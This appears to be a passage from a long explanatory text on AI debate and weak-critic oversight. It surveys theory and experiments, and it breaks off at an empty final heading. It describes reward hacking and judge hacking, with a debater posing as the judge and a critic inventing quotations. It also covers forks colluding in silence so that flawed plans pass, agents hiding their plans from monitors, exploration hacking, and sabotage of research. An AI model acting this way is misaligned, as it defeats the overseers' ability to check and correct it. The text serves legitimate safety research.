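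A human overseer who cannot solve a problem may still notice that something is missing from an answer. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of help in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, with a small language model in the overseer's place. The small model comments on a stronger model's answer, perhaps pointing out a forgotten condition. A frozen copy of the strong model, which sees the comment, acts as the teacher, and the student learns to match the teacher without seeing the comment. After each pass through the training questions, the updated model writes new answers and the small model criticises them.

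In one experiment, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised the answers of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On a test of following instructions, Phi-4's score rose from 61.6 per cent before training to a best of 68.7 per cent. In an earlier test, where Phi-4 could use the criticism to revise its answers, its score had risen to 72.1 per cent. The gain from training was therefore about two-thirds of the gain from revision, although the two tests used slightly different critics.

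The method worked less well for science questions. A smaller strong model scored 38.2 per cent at first on 121 questions held back from training, rose to 42.7 per cent in the sixth pass, and fell to 39.3 per cent by the tenth. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critics can point towards useful ideas but are less reliable when every step of an argument has to be right. Poor criticism can also do harm. In a separate science test that allowed 16 attempts at each question, Phi-4 found a correct answer to 83.8 per cent of questions without criticism, 92.4 per cent with a comment chosen because it had helped, and 83.3 per cent with one chosen because it had misled.

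During training, a comment counted only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Training therefore required the correct answer, even though the critic did not need to know it. For a transit plan, a human would have to judge whether the criticism had improved the plan, which would be about as hard as judging the original.

Still, the method provides much of what distillation does. The teacher and student start from the same weights, but the teacher is frozen, so developers can examine a fixed version in each round. Overseers can also convey their goals through comments, since a person can write that a plan neglects the shopkeepers without designing a better one.

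*Search-E1* (2026) alternates practice and self-distillation over several rounds, rather like waking experience and consolidation during sleep. During practice, a language model answers questions with a search engine and learns from reward. During self-distillation, the teacher receives extra information: the outline of the searches from one of the model's own attempts, without the evidence or the final answer. Because this information comes from the model's own attempts, a human critic has no role in this version.

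A persistent agent could go through a similar cycle, with a fork reading the human's comments each evening. If the fork were a language model, the comment about the shopkeepers would probably change its plan, because people in its training text usually revise their work when criticized. A brain-like fork would learn that the overseer cares about the shopkeepers. It might improve the plan for their sake, or it might add a paragraph about them to win approval, depending on what its reward function had trained it to want.

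## The debate game when the players keep their memories

An overseer who doesn't notice that a plan neglects the shopkeepers can't comment on the problem. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to look for such flaws, because it can win by exposing one. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in May 2018, two players argue in short turns up to a limit, and then a judge names the winner. The players may give the same answer.

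The game is zero-sum, and the judge might be told to choose the player who said the most useful true thing. Players choose which answer to defend, but a player who drops one line of argument for another loses. If the player who proposed Alaska hears the case for Bali and switches to Hawaii, the player who proposed Bali wins, because defeating Alaska was enough. This rule keeps debates short even when the full set of arguments and counterarguments is enormous.

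Debate's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is right, Irving and colleagues hope that both players will be honest in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own. They also hope that training can reach such an equilibrium and stay there.

### Counting primes before a weak judge

Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one player may offer a proof for it to check, it can settle the problems in NP. With a second player who may reply, the first wins if

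∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x such that, whatever reply y the opponent makes, the judge H accepts the first player's answer to question q. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

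For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If she correctly gives four for 1–8, she has to claim three for 9–16, where there are only two. Bob picks that half, and she must divide it again.

| Range Bob picks | Alice's claim | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
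| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime. Alice could have put the false count in a different range, but Bob would have picked that range instead. If she had said six and split that count correctly between the ranges, he would have had no false count to pick. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 halvings, but the judge would still only have to do addition and test whether one number is prime.

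The judge can decide a debate without reading all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called cross-examination, in which Alice writes down every step of a long calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If the calculation is a circuit of about a million logic gates (2²⁰), the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. The paper proves that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

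The players have a much harder job, because Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half of the range contains the lie. The 2018 theorem assumes that both players have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that without such power, a dishonest player can divide an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither player can find the false one, even if both know it exists. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had already appeared in earlier experiments.

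Newer rules put more of the burden on the player who makes the argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine Alice defending a claim that is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, being wrong about a single paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob can win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

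Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then each player's best strategy, whatever the other does, provided the problem has a sufficiently robust breakdown into subclaims. The rules reject some correct arguments, such as a chain of 50 uncertain steps that all have to be right. They also do little to help an expert with a sound hunch about a supplier, because the expert may have no subclaims to present.

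### Debates about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of its outline. Two players then saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which saw nothing else. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels.

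In the main version, both players named their digits before the first move, and the judge chose between those two. The honest player got credit for an image only by winning a separate game against each of the nine wrong digits. In another version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
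|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, accuracy rose by 15 points when the players chose the pixels, and by almost as much again when the liar had to commit to one claim. With four pixels, commitment made more than twice as much difference as letting the players choose. A liar who can change claims has many ways to win, and the honest player cannot rule them all out in a short debate.

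Most of the remaining errors involved particular digits. The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because players could reveal only the pixels that made up the digit. An honest player therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

The players in this experiment were search programs that did not learn. Before each move, they tried 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge's network. The results therefore show that honesty had an advantage when both sides played well. They do not show that a learning system would discover this advantage. Researchers later trained language models to debate in words.

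### Questions on which the truth loses

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied which debates reward the truth when both players argue as well as possible. In their model, the answer to the debated question depends on certain facts, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge reasons correctly from the revealed facts, but takes in only N arguments from each player and ignores that the players chose what to reveal.

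If the answer depends on no more than N facts, an honest player wins by revealing them all. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its supports are sound, and the judge knows nothing about any of them. An honest player needs ten arguments to prove the bridge is safe, while the opponent can talk about something else. On other questions, every new fact reverses the conclusion, so the last speaker wins. A dishonest player can also stall by raising an alarming problem with an obscure solution, which the honest player must use a turn to explain.

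Debate works better when the arguments are independent evidence. The judge can then add up their strengths, where an argument's strength is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Suppose the arguments that a plan is safe have strengths of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the arguments against have strengths of 1.2 and 0.9. A judge who started undecided and heard them all would reach 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9, a 71 per cent probability that the plan is safe. After only two arguments from each side, the total would be 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3, or 43 per cent. The safe plan loses because its support is spread over many moderate arguments. A third round would raise the probability to 57 per cent.

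Kovařík and Carey also found a case in which debate comes close to the truth long before the judge has heard everything. If the most that each fact can matter halves from one fact to the next, and players reveal the facts one binary digit at a time, the error is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋

L is the largest difference that all the facts together could make, and the brackets mean rounding down. The bound is L/8 after nine rounds and L/32 after 25.

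"AI Safety via Debate" suggests checking a debate by reversing the order of the speakers. If this changes the result much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In the six-pixel MNIST games with commitment, the honest player won 87.4 per cent of the time when moving first and 90.4 per cent when moving second, a fairly small difference.

### One agent on both sides

If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest using the same weights for both players, as in AlphaZero's self-play. The players also start out equally weak, so each meets an opponent at about its own level and both improve together.

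They also suggest letting each player see the other's activations from earlier turns. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and the nearest thing it has to thoughts. The two players would then in effect be one agent competing against itself. It would be trivial for Bob to discover a deliberate lie by Alice, though he would still have to convince a judge who can't see her activations. Training would treat the shared activations as fixed inputs, so it would not directly teach Alice to adjust her activations to disrupt Bob's play.

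Letting debaters read each other's activations would be harder with a persistent agent. Two fresh forks encode their thoughts in the same way, so each might learn to read the other. After months of separate work, the same pattern of activity could mean different things in each. The value function of a brain-like agent also affects which thoughts it pursues. If Alice loses whenever Bob sees her planning to mislead the judge, she may learn not to mislead, or to plan in a form that Bob doesn't recognise. Treating the activations as fixed inputs would not prevent her from learning to hide her plans, because she would still learn from the verdict.

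Memory also complicates a later addition to the rules, which lets a player question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the current exchange. This is meant to catch an opponent who changes the meaning of a word during a debate. For a persistent agent, developers would have to make the copy before the debate began, but the copy would still remember previous debates, including which definitions had been safest to give.

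### Why memory should make no difference

Irving and colleagues argue that remembering past debates does not change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the best strategy for a single debate guarantees a player an average score of v, whatever the opponent does. Using it in all T debates guarantees an average total of Tv, even against an opponent who remembers everything. The opponent also has a strategy that holds the player to an average of v in each debate, so no use of memory can guarantee the player more than Tv. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who chooses at random each time will break even on average, and remembering past games won't help the other player.

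The argument is correct if the players care only about the verdict. The more general result for repeated games is called the folk theorem, and *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) proves a version for patient players. When a two-player game repeats forever, almost any average result is possible in equilibrium as long as each player gets more than it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. In a zero-sum game, this condition leaves no room for bargaining, because one player can do better only if the other does worse, but players who share an interest can make deals that benefit both.

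Here is an example with invented numbers. Two forks of the agent that runs the company take turns proposing plans, and each plan has a flaw that the other fork could expose. The winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser gets −1. A proposer whose plan goes ahead gets another 1, because it wants the plan to happen.

| | Proposer | Critic | Each fork's average over two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic exposes the flaw | −1 | 1 | 0 |
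| Critic stays silent | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

In a single debate, the critic does better by speaking. Over many debates, both forks do better if both stay silent, and each can enforce this by exposing the flaws in all of the other's later plans if the other ever speaks. A fork that breaks the silence gains 2 points immediately but loses more later, as long as it values the next debate at least two-thirds as much as the present one. The judge then approves one flawed plan after another. Without the extra point for getting a plan adopted, silence would also average 0, and a fork that valued later debates even slightly less than the present one would always do better by speaking.

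A model that learns only from debate verdicts might never acquire such an interest, but a persistent agent also receives rewards for its other work. Forks made in the middle of a job would probably share an interest in continuing it. Irving and colleagues mention that the game could also stop being zero-sum if a player hacked the system that runs the debates so that both players always win. They also considered rewarding both players when both are honest, but this would require a definition of honesty that nobody has, and players could agree on consistent lies.

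### Learning from verdicts

The argument about memory also assumes that the players already know how to play optimally. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies players who must learn what convinces the judge. They debate a series of questions and hear a verdict after each one, but are never told the correct answer.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every time, and the correct answer is yes. Alice can use a strong argument or a weak one. The judge decides correctly after the strong argument but accepts whatever Bob says after the weak one. Suppose Alice begins by answering no with the weak argument, and Bob agrees with her. She wins, has no reason to change, and repeats the mistake in every later debate. If she chooses her first answer and argument at random, this happens a quarter of the time, so the expected number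 of mistakes in T debates is at least T/4.

If Bob's training only minimizes his losses in the worst case, he has no reason to object, even though he loses by agreeing. In the worst case, Alice has the right answer and the strong argument, so he loses every debate whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses he could have avoided, which they call regret. Bob then does best to object every time, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she finds the right answer and the strong argument.

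Competition can still be a poor way to learn. In another of their examples, players who minimized regret could be wrong in half of all debates, while two who cooperated would make at most one mistake. Cooperating players can use their debates as experiments to learn how the judge decides. This cooperation is safe only because Lechner and colleagues assume that both players want the right answer, whereas the two silent forks cooperate for a different purpose.

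Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating players can learn with at most d mistakes when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k × d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never do so. So if a judge occasionally errs throughout a persistent agent's life, experience alone may not correct the effects.

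Players can also forget. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer need it, and then lose to a player that starts lying again. Developers can reduce this risk by having players debate saved versions of earlier opponents, though it isn't guaranteed to work. In a persistent agent, other work between debates could also weaken the ability to expose lies.

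### What arguing does to the person who argues

Debate could change what a player believes as well as how it plays. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured this in people at four international debating competitions, held in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 participants came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions, such as whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement.

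The organisers assigned sides at random, so any later difference between the two sides had to come from the assignment. Debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed the debaters at the start of the competition, just before each debate and just after it. They asked how likely certain facts were to be true, and how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

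Before they knew their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs about the facts. After preparation, each group's beliefs had shifted towards the facts that helped its case, leaving a gap of about 7 percentage points. An hour of hearing both sides reduced the gap only to about 5 points. The gap in confidence about the other rooms was about 6 points before the debate and 8 after it. For the charities, there was no clear difference before the debate and a small one afterwards.

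At the end of the online competitions' qualifying rounds, on the second day, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80 per cent as large as it had been just after the debates. Before the debate, debaters with more than the median years of experience had a smaller gap in factual beliefs than the others, about 4 points compared with 10, but they were just as biased in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The adjudicators at the online competitions, who knew debating well, expected the bias and predicted a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, when the actual gap was 7.8.

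These effects are only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Debate also reduced political disagreement about facts. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that supported it, and afterwards the difference was only 1.4 points. Many debaters had just argued against their own politics. The debaters' lasting bias was toward the side they had argued.

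Whether a brain-like agent would persuade itself in this way depends on why people do. One theory is that sincere people are more convincing, so believing your own case helps you win. Schwardmann and colleagues found weak evidence that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received slightly higher scores. If this is the main reason people persuade themselves, whether the agent does too might depend on how much it is rewarded for looking sincere.

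Another explanation is that people look mainly for arguments on their own side and then treat what they found as a fair sample. In the competitions, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. If each argument multiplies the odds by 1.15, one extra argument moves an undecided debater to 53.5 per cent and an undecided opponent to 46.5 per cent, a gap of 7 points. The actual imbalance explained only an estimated 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the gap in confidence. But any agent that learns from arguments it went looking for could mistake them for a fair sample, whatever its drives.

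A language model with fixed weights would lose such a bias when the conversation ended, but a persistent agent would carry it into later work. Players in the debate game choose their own answers, so an agent would usually argue for what it already believed and become surer of it. The effects might roughly cancel if the agent instead argued both sides of every question equally often. Developers could also avoid changing the original agent's beliefs by having two temporary forks debate and then deleting them, but the original would then learn nothing from the verdict.

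## Language models trained and tested in debate

The players in the 2018 pixel game were search programs that did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Language models can argue in words and learn from the verdict. Some experiments run debates between already trained models to test whether a judge decides more accurately after hearing both sides. Others train the debaters on the verdict, as Irving and colleagues intended. By late 2026 both kinds of experiment had produced successes and failures, almost all on questions with known answers. In the most encouraging training result, an opponent kept a model from learning to fool its judge, but only after the researchers limited how much the opponent could write.

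### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the reward. The trained model uses the same weights to play both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a short critique. A smaller model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is right. It votes eight times, and each player's reward is their share of the votes, so if six favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

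For comparison, they trained Alice without an opponent. She soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior called reward hacking. This can look like progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 60 of her right answers and 6 of her wrong ones. Her average reward is 0.66. If she learns to write so persuasively that the judge accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones, her reward rises to 0.92, although she has learned no mathematics. Meanwhile, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth falls from 0.64 to 0.29. Kenton and colleagues used this correlation to detect reward hacking.

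In the real experiment, Alice began inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution alone | 72.6% |
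| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. They also kept Alice's accuracy close to its peak as training went on, whereas without Bob it fell. This second finding is more useful, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that stays accurate even if they train for too long.

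Training did not make Bob honest. He had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped and to quibble about the wording of the problem. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented judge hacking here, but they leave Bob little room to explain a subtle error.

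The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the verdicts stayed more accurate with her reply than without it, and her solutions became almost as good as those from training with the normal judge and no reply.

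In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Training on verdicts overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about its usual level. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a goal the model has learned is likely to be harder to remove than a sentence in its prompt.

They also trained Bob separately, using the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A judge that is hard to convince of the truth limits what debaters can learn from it, however much they know.

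It isn't clear how much the contest contributes. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside Alice helped no more than having no critic. But Kenton and colleagues also cite a study that imitated training by picking the best of many samples, where adding a critic improved accuracy and optimizing that critic added little. They describe another experiment, on easier mathematics, in which the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic fooled the judge increasingly often with spurious objections.

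Whether Bob's tactics matter depends on what happens to him after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare him to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that he may lie, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training.

### The first experiments with language models

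In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied an easier situation, in which the debaters knew something the judge did not. Two language models read a short story from the QuALITY dataset and defended different answers to a multiple-choice question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Language-model judges chose correctly 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

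The other baseline was consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Debate did better, but the comparison made debate look better than it should have, because the judge was so inclined to agree that it sided with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time.

Kenton also led a study that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate again helped when the judge could not see the story. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gain therefore came from debaters finding the right passage for a judge who could not look it up.

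Neither study trained its debaters on verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, on verdicts from debates about stories the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts so that it would be less agreeable and its confidence would be more reliable. Each debater gave two speeches for an assigned answer.

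At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate after both. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that side. Training moved the model towards preferring speech 0 to speech 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁)))

with γ = 7 for debate. If one speech left the judge 80 per cent confident and the other 60 per cent, the target was 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 0.80. The model learned from the size of the difference as well as from which speech did better.

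The debater won 31 per cent of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67 per cent afterwards. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points, though the training did not reward the debaters for making the judge accurate. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

To find out why, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with stronger forms of consultancy. These are averages over models from different stages of training.

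| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from the judge seeing a case for each answer. Debates with one round of speeches, in which neither debater could reply, worked as well as debates with two, so refutation seems to have helped little. This is a problem for the theory, which depends on debaters refuting lies. However, having an opponent did seem to influence what the models learned. After training, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also transferred much better than the consultants' to a judge they had not trained with, which suggests that the debaters had learned fewer tricks specific to one judge.

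### When an opponent helps the judge

More recent studies have again run debates without training, using stronger models and problems the judge can read in full. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, and a copy of it agreed or disagreed. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right.

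They scored judges by macro-F1, which combines performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves every answer scores poorly. The table shows how the score changed when a critic joined the proposer, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
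| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could measure both conditions before relying on a judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by Elasky and colleagues, adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge must be above a certain level of ability.

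The critic mainly made judges reject more wrong answers. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Approving a wrong answer is the error that matters most in training, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Further rounds after the first critique made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues did not train on the verdicts, so their results do not rule out that longer debates would teach the debaters something useful.

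People may judge debates better than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved human judgements, especially those of less confident people. Results for model judges were mixed. In one condition, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though not quite statistically significantly. A developer who replaces human judges with a model therefore can't assume that results from people will hold for the model.

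### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

All these judges faced arguments that a good critic could in principle refute. Obfuscated arguments, where neither player can find the flaw, are a harder case. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and reported such arguments in *Debate update* in 2020. They had no remedy and thought the problem might limit both debate and amplification.

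Suppose Alice says that 8,633 is prime, when it is actually 89 × 97. If it had factors other than 1 and itself, at least one would be between 2 and 92, so Alice divides that range into 2–31, 32–61 and 62–92 and says that none contains a factor. Bob tries a few divisions, finds 89, and challenges the third claim. A judge can check his answer by multiplying 89 by 97.

Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both players that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one on an ordinary computer. Alice again divides the possible factors into ranges and says that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of her claims is false but not which. If she divides each range into ten and he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of picking the false claim at each level, and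 a one in a million chance of picking it at all of the first six levels. The judge will probably end up checking a small range that really contains no factor, and Alice will win.

In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too. In a debate about whether a drug is safe or a plan will work, the players might have equally good grounds for thinking an argument is wrong but have no test to show the judge. Training would then reward Alice for dividing questions in unhelpful ways. Barnes has since suggested that such arguments may be possible only in certain circumstances, because the chance of error has to be spread over many small claims. If researchers could recognise those circumstances, they might be able to exclude them.

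### Two ways to rewrite the rules

One remedy, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a human could check given enough time. Bob then challenges a single step, as in cross-examination. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest player needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest player can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

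Human judgement varies, so one version of the rules uses probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. She says 75 per cent of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this, the developers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent.

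This works well only if small differences in human opinion have small effects on the conclusion. The proof expresses this with a number K. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², but not with the length of the argument, and can still be very large. With K = 1, the published rules require the raters' share to be within about 0.17 percentage points of Alice's figure, and checking this takes roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

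The method also excludes any argument too long to write out, as well as judgements that rest on tacit knowledge.

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the branching arguments but no longer requires Bob to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, divides the question into claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right about the direction, and she gains more if the error is large.

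In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, which protected her under the old rules but now puts her at a disadvantage. If she picks a claim that happens to be true, Bob's estimate is only 10 points too low, so she has little to gain.

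Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average winnings low with a limited amount of extra computation, even if her claims are obfuscated. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if she can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A conclusion that needs ten claims to be true has ρ = 10, because a 1 per cent risk to each can add up to a 10 per cent risk overall. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the rules reject that answer. An earlier version of the paper used a definition of stability that made the main theorem false, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

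The guarantee is weak for long arguments. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels of division. After three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ = 10. Training would have to detect a reward that small despite random variation in human verdicts. Bob's work also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

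The newer rules from Li and colleagues have a similar drawback. If Alice's answer is wrong, a debate catches her with probability 1/ρᵈ, which is 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels. Developers can allow more fragile arguments if they use more computation to check them.

### A safety case that depends on continued training

Good rules are only one part of an argument that a trained system is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest of the argument for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It rests on four claims:

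1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate will stay low while it is in use.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids some winning strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. For instance, it might hold back counterarguments it does not want people to know about. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule it out. The second claim holds only if the judges have no serious systematic biases and the debate rules defeat obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues also note that tacit research judgement may be hard to defend in a debate.

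The third claim requires training to continue during use. The developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and every k steps they retrain the agent with the same reward function as before. The agent therefore stays under the same pressure to be truthful. This works only in a low-stakes setting, where the agent can't do much damage in the k steps between retrainings.

To keep the stakes low, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers use the paper only if it passes several separate debates, and then reset the data centre. Suppose a run contains 200 decisions, the agent gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and successful sabotage would take ten wrong decisions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 25,000. An agent that could remember its earlier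 runs might spread the ten wrong decisions over several runs. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument fails if runs can coordinate, and that the agent might also interfere with the resets.

They do not think developers could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. A later critique, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), objects that work on alignment safety cases pays too little attention to how engineers in other industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The sketch does plan for changes during use, but continued training could also make the agent more capable, and Buhl and colleagues warn that a more capable agent might need fewer wrong decisions to do harm. The fourth claim would need new evidence each time the agent became more capable.

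### What a persistent agent would change

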